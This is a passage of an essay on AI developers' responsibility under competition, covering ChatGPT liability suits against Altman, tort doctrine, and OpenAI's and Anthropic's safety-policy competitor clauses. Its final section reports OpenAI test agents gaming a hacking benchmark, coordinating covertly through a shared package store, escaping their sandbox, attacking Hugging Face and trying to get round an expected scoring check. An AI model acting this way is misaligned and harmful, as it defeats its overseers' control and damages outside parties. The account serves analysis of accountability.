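Seven more suits followed in November 2025, all naming Altman. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o out to dominate the market (Fortune, 2025). On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped twelve cases, including the Raines', as San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI and Altman supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. The judge also paused the cases until a trial judge could take over. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs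 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

Eight state attorneys general filed complaints against OpenAI on 14 October, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Four private suits filed the same day will probably join the coordinated cases. California's suit of November 2026 instead concerns a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Apparently no court had ruled by early December on whether Altman is personally liable for anything ChatGPT did.

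The plaintiffs differ in how specifically they describe Altman's conduct. The Florida Attorney General, who sued in June 2026, alleges that he "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment of ChatGPT", a description that could fit the head of almost any technology company. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges more narrowly that Altman overruled his safety team because he feared OpenAI was falling behind. Narrow charges are easier to disprove, but they are also the kind that could lead a court to hold a person responsible.

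OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025 by denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and saying that he had been at risk long before he used it. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In both cases OpenAI mainly disputes causation and foresight, which correspond to Thompson's causal test and to the part of his volitional test that concerns ignorance.

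### When an officer is personally liable

Companies exist partly so that the people who own and run them need not pay the company's debts. But someone who commits a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence, is personally liable for it even when acting for a company. In most American states, an officer is liable if he took part in the wrong, directed it or authorised it, but not merely because of his position.

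The leading California case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, a resident put up outdoor lights, and the residents' association ordered her to remove them. An intruder attacked her on the night she switched them off. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors individually. A plaintiff must show that a director took part in the harmful conduct, or negligently failed to act on a danger under his control that he knew or should have known about. The plaintiff must also show that an ordinarily prudent person, knowing what the director knew at the time, would have acted differently.

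The court added that officers must not expose outsiders to unreasonable risk, even when the shareholders would agree that doing so is good for the company. This defeats a common way of using competition as an excuse. An executive may have a duty to investors to beat Google, but that does not reduce his duty to the people who use the product.

If Altman moved the date and turned down requests for more testing, he clearly took part in the decision. If he only approved a launch plan that Murati and others had prepared, the plaintiffs will have to rely on what he should have known. Negligence also suits a claim against an individual better than strict product liability, the Raines' other main theory. Strict liability applies to those who make or sell a defective product, however careful they were, and Altman's lawyers can reply that the company, not Altman, made and sold ChatGPT.

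Causation may be harder for the Raines to prove than participation, because the tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week concerned catastrophic risks, not a teenager's conversations about suicide. The Raines have a better argument about how OpenAI tested for self-harm. They infer from a document it published with its next major model, GPT-5, that it had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. GPT-4o got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in those tests, but only 73.5 per cent when testers held longer conversations with it. Another month of single-question tests would not have revealed this weakness, so the Raines have to show that OpenAI would have run a different kind of test if it had had more time, or that it should have done so whatever the deadline.

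### If every developer tests this little

OpenAI might also argue that its tests were as thorough as anyone else's in 2024. This resembles the excuse from competition, because a company that does more than its rivals bears a cost that they avoid. American courts have had a standard answer since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed forecasts that would have given them time to take shelter. Their owner argued that hardly any tug company supplied radios.

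Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, so the owner should have provided one. If common practice set the legal standard of care, an industry could lower that standard by competing on price until no company could afford to be careful.

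Industry custom still counts as evidence. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a man injured in a crash argued that his pickup truck should have had electronic stability control as standard. Toyota showed that none of its competitors fitted it as standard to their pickups either. California's Supreme Court held that this was not a defence in itself, but that the jury could consider it when weighing the design's risks against its benefits. Toyota won the case. Rivals' practices can show that a precaution is expensive or makes a product worse in some other way.

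Evidence about rivals may help OpenAI less than it helped Toyota, because by May 2024 developers had been releasing chatbots to the public for less than two years and had no settled practice for testing long conversations about suicide. A jury may be more interested in OpenAI's own habits. The company had a written framework for testing, and Murati had postponed launches before when safety staff asked her to. Testing long conversations also costs little compared with training a model, much as radios would have cost the tug owner little.

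### The captain and the launch date

OpenAI has not argued that competition left it no choice over GPT-4o, and it could hardly do so while denying that Google influenced the date. The plaintiffs bring up competition as a motive that makes the conduct worse. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) puts "facing competition from other AI companies" at the start of its charge against Altman. But if a court rejects OpenAI's denial, someone will surely say that Altman had no choice, so it matters whether that would be a good excuse.

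Thompson takes his model for this question, Aristotle's sea captain, from the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle called throwing the cargo overboard a mixed act, closer to a voluntary one, because the captain moves his own limbs and could refuse. The captain faces a hard choice, unlike a man whom the wind carries off his feet, who has no choice and does nothing.

Altman was not physically forced to act, like Aristotle's man carried off by the wind, but he may have resembled the captain who throws cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm. Aristotle allowed that we pardon people who do wrong under pressure that no human being could bear. But he thought it absurd to say that pleasant or admirable things compel us, because then everything we do would be compelled. On this view, the threat of losing a ship can excuse an act in a way that the prospect of a prize cannot, and taking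 the headlines from Google looks much more like a prize.

California criminal law similarly allows a defence of duress only when a threat makes a person reasonably believe his life is in danger, so losing business does not qualify. Contract law recognises economic duress, where one party forces an agreement by threatening the other's livelihood. But the threat must be wrongful, and Google did nothing wrong by holding its conference.

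Someone who harms others in a genuine emergency may still owe them compensation. In November 1905, a steamship was unloading at Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, and the waves drove it against the timbers. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the crew had acted prudently but that the shipowner must pay for the damage to the dock, because he had saved his vessel at another person's expense. Maritime law has long applied a similar principle to jettisoned cargo, requiring everyone whose property survives to share the loss. Safety testing mainly protects a company's customers, so a company that had to cut part of it to survive would still owe them something afterwards.

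OpenAI could have survived a delay of a few weeks. ChatGPT already ran on earlier models, and subscribers would presumably have kept paying for them. The company expected revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024, or about $71 million a week. If, for illustration, a three-week delay had cut revenue in those weeks by a tenth, OpenAI would have lost about $21 million, in a year when it was trying to raise up to $7 billion from investors.

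The best argument for haste is that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and needed those investors to believe that it led the field, while Google had far more money. If reporters had written in May that OpenAI was slipping behind, it might have raised less in the autumn and had fewer chips to train its next model. Talented researchers might have gone elsewhere. All this could have cost OpenAI much more than $21 million. But these losses were uncertain, and if the argument excused haste here, it would excuse haste before any launch that fell near a competitor's.

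OpenAI could also have had the publicity without rushing the safety tests. In February 2024 it had shown the public Sora, its video-generating model, months before releasing it, and on 13 May it demonstrated GPT-4o's new voice features but released them later. It could have done the same with the whole model. Or it could have followed its own fallback plan and launched the version that the preparedness team had already tested. Unlike the captain, who had to choose between the cargo and the ship, OpenAI could probably have kept its 13 May date and finished the tests.

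### Hindsight and the people who report upwards

This argument may be too quick, because everyone who makes it now knows that Adam Raine died. In a 1995 study, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify them. Most of those who read similar evidence but were also told that the flood had happened concluded that the city had been negligent. Telling people about hindsight bias did not significantly reduce it.

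The choice of launch date was probably one of many decisions that OpenAI's leaders made in May 2024. The tests had found nothing alarming, and staff expected the model to pass. Eleven months and many other decisions separate the launch from Adam's death. Anyone who calls 13 May the moment when things went wrong is singling out one decision from a long series because a lawsuit has made it famous.

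A chief executive also has to act on what other people tell him. Altman did not run the tests, and he could not have read all the results. If Murati told him that the team had a plan, that a week was enough and that the early results were good, an ordinarily prudent person might well have gone ahead. Under *Frances T.*, a court must judge him by what he knew, so his defence may depend on messages that the public has not seen.

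The defence is weaker if Altman created the conditions in which his staff reported to him. Testers who have nine days can report only what they find in that time, and they know which answer would be welcome if the launch party invitations have already gone out. On Thompson's account, Altman should also have known that hurried testers miss things. If he chose the date and Murati enforced it, each is answerable for what they did, so her part would not clear him.

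Hindsight is less of a problem in judging the eleven months after the launch. At the TED conference in April 2025, Altman defended his approach to safety by saying that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". This is a reasonable justification for early release only if the company looks for problems and fixes them. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes OpenAI's August 2025 admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that it had learned this "over time". The Raines also complain that in February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of forbidden content to a section on taking extra care, though the new rules still told ChatGPT not to encourage it.

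By the winter, OpenAI had no launch date to meet for GPT-4o, so Google's conference was no longer a reason to limit testing. The company could have tested long conversations at any time. If its executives already knew that the safeguards weakened in such conversations, their inaction would be harder to excuse than the rush in May, and when Altman learned of the problem would matter more than when he launched the model.

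## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

If OpenAI had blamed Google for the rush in May 2024, it would have been making an excuse after the event. Since then, two developers have changed their safety policies to allow in advance for what rivals might do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another company released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop building models that it could not make safe, partly because it could not count on others to stop too. Both companies now maintain that what they owe the public depends partly on how their competitors behave.

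### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI tested GPT-4o under the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Under the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates a model High if the model significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It may not release a High model without adequate safeguards, and it must halt work on a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

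The exception appears in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, it promises to meet four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
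- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

Critics objected to the clause at once (Fortune, 2025), but it is more careful than the ordinary replacement excuse, "they would have done it anyway", which is only a forecast. The clause requires OpenAI to wait until a rival has released something, and then to admit publicly that it is lowering its standards.

However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. The condition about overall risk is also weaker if several companies adopt the same rule, because increases that seem negligible individually can add up, as they did when Glover's bandits took one bean from each bowl. Suppose, using invented figures, that one careless developer's model has a 5 per cent chance of enabling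 a catastrophe, and that four careful developers' models have an independent 1 per cent chance each. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 8.7 per cent. If one careful developer relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 4 per cent, the total rises by less than three percentage points, which its leaders might not consider a meaningful increase. If all four do the same, the total reaches 19.3 per cent, although each of them is still safer than the careless one.

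The clause makes more sense when one careless release is enough to create the whole danger. If terrorists can already get everything they need from a rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards against giving the same help add little protection. The safeguards still matter if terrorists don't know about the rival's model or can't run it, or if OpenAI's model is better.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate measures in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

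Anthropic replaced this on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. The company sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets, "not hard commitments".

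In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.
- One company might find it impossible to meet the requirements for later models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

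Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reported.

Only the argument about rivals supports giving up the pause itself. The argument from impossibility is weaker than it first appears, because under the old policy Anthropic would pause when safeguards were out of reach. It may well be unable to keep the best state hackers out, but it can refrain from building the model they would want to steal. Ambiguous tests are likewise a reason to improve the tests or leave a wider margin.

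Anthropic makes that argument in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), where it describes a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe. This is a justification rather than an excuse, because Anthropic claims that carrying on would be the better choice. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up its promise because of a forecast, whereas Aristotle's captain was already in a storm when he threw his cargo overboard.

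Both sides now make the earlier promise sound more absolute than it was. In the 2023 version, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless attempt to build dangerous AI. A footnote in the October 2024 version went further by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the American government. So Anthropic had a competitor clause before OpenAI did. In 2026 it made the exception the general rule, and it now promises to delay only in certain situations.

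| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Every rival at that level can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
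| A careless rival is close behind or ahead | Nothing definite, though it "would strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic has therefore promised to be careful when doing so would barely weaken its competitive position, or when all its competitors are careful too. The second promise is one a sensible player would make in an assurance game. But a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it, and the industry will probably always have one.

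If Anthropic thinks the industry's models pose a high risk and defends going ahead by pointing to its rivals, it has committed to publishing what it knows about those rivals' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors, must both approve the risk report. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to report what it has done to encourage regulation.

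Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and that it announced the change openly, before it was in difficulty. It was honest to do this rather than keep the old wording and define the missing safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, an option Anthropic says it rejected. But people rely on a promise mainly for when keeping it is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one just as it expected keeping it to become hard. Employees who joined because of the pause commitment, and rivals who might have copied it, were entitled to expect more than a plan subject to revision.

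### Where the policies stood in December 2026

In the second half of 2026, both companies showed more restraint than the exceptions in their policies might suggest. In August, OpenAI found that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also said that the framework no longer suited its models and that it would write a new version. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. By early December, OpenAI had apparently neither published the full rewrite nor invoked the competitor clause.

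If OpenAI did invoke the clause, it is less clear who would do the study needed to confirm "rigorously" that a rival's safeguards are worse. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. An earlier revision had clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November, nine months after saying that it could not promise to hold back alone, Anthropic paused on its own. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It also paused the general release of new frontier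 models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

This makes it harder for either company to claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But a delay of weeks, on terms the company chooses, is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause the old policy might have required. It is harder to say what a developer would owe if its rivals refused to hold back for a year or more.

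### Hardin's herdsman

Philosophers usually approach this question through the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more, but all lose when everyone does. The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the idea its name in a 1968 article in Science. He imagined a pasture open to all, where each herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin put at nearly +1, but shares the cost of overgrazing with the others, so his own part of that cost is only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

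Hardin's figures need a small amendment, because if each extra animal brings its owner 1 unit of gain and does the group 1 unit of damage, nobody ends up worse off when every herdsman adds one. Suppose instead that ten herdsmen share the damage equally and each extra animal does 2 units of it. A herdsman who adds one gains 1 unit and bears 0.2 units of damage, so he comes out 0.8 ahead. If all ten add one, each gains 1 and bears 2, so all are worse off by 1. A herdsman who holds back while the other nine add one gains nothing and still bears 1.8.

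Hardin thought it useless, and rather cruel, to appeal to the conscience of a herdsman on a shared pasture. Anyone who asks him to hold back for the common good is openly warning him that people will condemn him as irresponsible if he refuses, but also implying that they will secretly think him a simpleton if he agrees, since he will be standing aside while the rest exploit the pasture. Hardin was mainly worried about population, and argued that such appeals also defeat themselves over time, because if only conscientious people have fewer children, each generation will contain fewer conscientious people. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" instead, meaning rules such as taxes that people accept because they bind everybody.

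Anthropic's argument that the least careful developers would set the pace is Hardin's argument applied to companies. If careful developers stopped, investors and customers would move to those that kept going, and the industry would gradually be made up of people who had never seen much reason to stop.

But Hardin's pasture is a special case. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had looked after shared land and water for centuries without a government or private owner taking over. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The villagers could easily count the cows, and they knew one another. Hardin later accepted that he should have written about an *unmanaged* commons.

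Comparing AI companies to Hardin's herdsmen also makes the companies look better than they should. The herdsmen ruin their own pasture, but most of the people a dangerous model might hurt have no part in the competition.

### A duty that lapses without an enforcer

In "International Business, Morality, and the Common Good" (1992), the American business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued that multinational companies sometimes have no moral obligation to contribute to the common good of the world. He borrowed the reasoning from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that nobody is obliged to follow moral rules when others will take advantage of them for doing so. A government solves this problem by punishing those who cheat. No government has that kind of authority over multinational companies, so a company that takes on a cost for everyone's benefit gives an advantage to competitors that don't.

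Velasquez limited the claim carefully. It applies only if

- the companies compete, and no international body can enforce the rule on all of them
- bearing the cost would put a company at a serious disadvantage
- the companies do not deal with one another repeatedly
- they have no effective way of signalling to one another that they can be relied on

He gave protecting the ozone layer and preventing global warming as examples. He called his own conclusion deplorable and urged governments to set up an international enforcer.

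A company that meets others again and again can reward those who cooperate and retaliate against those who don't. Suppose the numbers in the earlier table of two developers were profits per round. A company that takes care alongside a careful rival earns 3 each time. If it rushes, it earns 4 once, and then 2 in every later round because the rival no longer trusts it. If δ is the chance that another round will follow, taking care pays as long as

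3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. So two selfish companies have reason to cooperate if each expects at least an even chance of meeting again on similar terms.

Frontier developers meet this test much better than the companies Velasquez had in mind. There are only a handful of them, and they release new models every few months, hire one another's staff and test one another's products. They can also signal to one another. Anthropic publishes risk reports and, as Amodei writes, has begun working with outside evaluators who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is also a signal, because rivals would know from its silence that it was keeping to its rules. On the ordinary facts of the industry, Velasquez's conditions are not met and his exemption does not apply.

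One defense of the companies against this conclusion is that they have poor information about each other. Rivals can see a released model but not a training run, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of the situations described in its own policy applies. This is a fair point, but the companies control much of that information, so a developer that keeps its safeguards secret can't complain that nobody can tell who is trustworthy.

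The better defence is that the contest may not be repeated in the relevant sense. Some executives believe that one of the next few models will speed up AI research so much that rivals can't catch up with its owner. For them the next round might be the last, so δ falls well below 1/2 and the threat of retaliation no longer deters them. Velasquez's argument would then apply after all, just when carelessness would do most harm. It would be strange to count this in the company's favour, since an executive who thinks the stakes are so high can't claim to be ignorant of them.

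Later events have weakened even his own examples. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, said it would phase out the worst of them altogether, which went further than the treaty then required. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, so the phase-out was not much of a sacrifice. But its managers had made restraint affordable, partly by supporting international limits that would also bind competitors.

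The argument may also justify too much. If rival dairies water their milk and add chalk, and no inspector comes, an honest dairy is at a serious disadvantage, but few people would conclude that it may add chalk too. Velasquez's argument is most plausible for costs that a company bears to improve the world. It is much less plausible for precautions against the company's own product killing people, which are the subject of both AI policies.

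### When everyone is doing it

Ronald Green, another American ethicist, argued in "When Is 'Everyone's Doing It' a Moral Justification?" (1991) that other people's bad conduct sometimes justifies joining in, and he proposed five conditions for telling when. Roughly, holding back must substantially disadvantage the person who does it and do little to reduce the harm, and joining in must not do serious harm of its own or encourage others to do the same.

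OpenAI's conditions resemble Green's in some ways. By promising not to increase the overall risk meaningfully, the company addresses the harm its own conduct would add. By staying more protective than the rival, it tries not to lower everyone else's standards. But OpenAI's clause has no condition about cost, so the company could relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release even if keeping them would lose it no customers. The clause also applies when only one rival is careless. If four developers kept their safeguards and one did not, keeping them would still be the common practice, and Green's argument would give OpenAI no reason to relax its own.

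Anthropic's change fits Green's argument even less well because, by Anthropic's own account, the situation it fears had not arisen. No one can justify giving up a practice by saying that everyone has abandoned it if they haven't yet. Green's argument might help Anthropic later, when it makes a decision about a particular model and can point to what rivals have released. The policy requires Anthropic to make roughly that comparison in its risk reports, so these individual decisions may be easier to defend than the decision to drop the promise.

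### Working for an agreement

Baylor Johnson, an environmental philosopher, argued in 2003 that each user's duty in a tragedy of the commons is to work for a collective agreement that would save the resource, and to keep to the agreement once it exists. He thought most people wrongly assume that each user should cut back to the amount that would be sustainable if everyone took the same. Cutting back is meant to save the resource, but one person who does so alone can't reasonably expect to save it, since others may take what he leaves.

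Anthropic's current policy is close to Johnson's position, since it lists what the company would do under a common regime, declines to do all of it alone, and says the company will press for the regime. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) show that it takes at least some of its goals seriously, since it finished one on finding weaknesses in its safeguards nearly three months early. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI's clause contains only half of Johnson's view, because it lets the company stop holding back if it would be the only one doing so, but gives it no duty in return to seek an agreement.

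Johnson's argument depends heavily on the number of actors. One fishing boat among thousands makes no visible difference to the stock, but one frontier developer among five might account for a fifth of the danger, and the other four will certainly notice if it stops. Developers can also easily claim to be meeting the duty he describes, to work for a collective agreement, and such claims are hard to check. A chief executive can give speeches in favour of regulation for years while her company builds whatever it likes, and nobody can identify when she failed to work hard enough for an agreement.

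In a 2010 reply to Johnson about climate change, Marion Hourdequin agreed that people should work for collective rules but thought they should also cut their own emissions. One of her reasons was integrity. Someone who campaigns for everyone to use less fuel but uses as much as she can herself has inconsistent commitments. The other reason was the example people set. Hourdequin drew on the Confucian idea that people are formed by their relationships and learn from one another how to act. Johnson treats the other users' behaviour as fixed, but seeing one person's restraint may change what the rest think is normal.

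Hourdequin's argument fits AI better than it fits climate. Hardly anyone changes their habits because a stranger sold his car. But within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic lists these developments among the policy's successes in the same post that withdrew its promise to pause. If Anthropic's example led other companies to make such promises, it may also lead them to withdraw theirs. Mowshowitz records critics asking why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

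Integrity is a harder test to apply to a company, and it doesn't settle how much restraint is enough. Anthropic need not bankrupt itself to be consistent, but it does have to accept some of the costs it wants the law to impose on everyone. Its delay in November, which Amodei presented as a first step towards the rules he was proposing, is the sort of action Hourdequin has in mind. OpenAI made a similar claim for its own pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said the pause had a competitive cost and also argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. Both statements can be true, and together they support Hourdequin, since the company bore the cost and then cited it to argue for common standards.

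Johnson is right that a developer can stop contributing directly to a harm and still make matters worse, a point that Hourdequin's reply can obscure. This might happen if the developer stopped for good, said nothing and let its staff move to less careful rivals. Restraint by one company is most valuable when it is public, limited and paired with an offer that others can accept.

### Responsibility without blame

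The American political theorist Iris Marion Young went further than Johnson in separating the duty to fix a problem from blame for causing it. Her main example, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), was clothing made in sweatshops. Shoppers, retailers and factory managers all help keep the system going, mostly by acting within the law and the accepted rules. Young thought blaming them all would be inaccurate and make them defensive. She argued that they instead share a forward-looking responsibility to join with others in changing the system. How much each should do depends on their power over the system, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others.

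By these measures, frontier developers have more to do than almost anyone. They have great power over how the industry behaves, and it has made their founders very rich. If they sincerely want to be careful, they also have an interest in rules that stop rivals from taking advantage of their caution. And a few chief executives can organise much more easily than millions of shoppers.

Young's approach helps with the part of the problem that Thompson found hardest, the harm left over after a critic has blamed everyone for their own lapses. It also gives OpenAI and Anthropic a responsibility to do something about competition even if neither is to blame for it. But Young held that people who neglect this responsibility deserve criticism rather than blame. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that if a person had a duty to act last year and did not, it is hard to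 see why nobody should blame her for that now.

Nussbaum seems to be right, at least about people this powerful. A shopper who never gets round to joining a campaign has many other demands on her time, but a developer that cites the lack of common rules in its own safety policy has shown that it knows what is missing. If it then does little to establish those rules, it is to blame for that neglect, in addition to any blame it deserves for a particular model.

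### Lobbying as a test of sincerity

When a company complains that rules are missing, its lobbying is some of the best evidence of whether it wants them. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. The following year, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to any developer that built very expensive models and did business in the state. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing catastrophic harm.

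OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government, not the states, should regulate such risks. William Saunders and another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied in a public letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that it had been proposed. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

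A company can oppose one bill without opposing all regulation. SB 1047 may have been badly drafted, and a single national law would be simpler to follow than fifty state laws. A company may also reasonably try to improve a law that will bind it. Anthropic also lobbied for changes to the bill that reduced the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

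OpenAI's record is weaker on the more important question of whether it supports another rule that would bind it and its rivals about as firmly. It had opposed a binding state law on the grounds that the matter belonged to the federal government. But in March 2025 it sent the White House proposals for a national AI policy. Citing competition with China, it asked for relief from state laws and offered a *voluntary* partnership with the federal government in return. A month later, within eight months of opposing the state law, it published the competitor clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival does not match them.

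If OpenAI ever faces a rival's reckless release, the danger will be real whatever its lobbyists said in 2024, so some versions of the excuse survive. But the lobbying weakens the plea that nobody was there to hold the rivals back. Similarly, under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a person cannot use duress as a defence if he recklessly put himself in a situation where he was likely to be coerced. Velasquez's argument fails here for the same reason. He excused companies because they had no enforcer, and he wanted one created, so a company that works to prevent one cannot rely on his conclusion. On Johnson's view, such a company would have neglected the only duty he leaves in place.

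The letter counts against OpenAI as evidence of what it wanted, whether or not it swayed the governor. OpenAI might answer that the letter changed nothing, since Google, Meta and prominent members of Congress also opposed the bill, and Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto. That is the replacement excuse again, and it doesn't change what the letter shows about OpenAI's aims.

A company can also change its mind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for all developers. If OpenAI now supports a law that would make such standards binding, it will deserve more sympathy for what it does while it waits for other developers. That sympathy would not extend to the models it released while it was arguing against such a law.

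## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It is much harder to say who was responsible for this than for a company's lobbying against a bill, where someone signs the letter. Different people at OpenAI had designed the test, built the isolation, answered the alarms and restarted the test after an outage, and apparently none of them wanted an attack. The problem of many hands arose inside a single company, and it is unclear whether the agents count as extra hands.

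### A message board for cheating

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to attack a target program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so it relied on a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, to contain them. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use the same internal store of software packages.

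OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some of those may be impossible. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for one another in the software store and use flaws in it to reach the internet.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, arranged an outside investigation of the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

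Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the task. But their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read through their work and disqualify cheats, a check OpenAI had never set up. They were trying to get around this check, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

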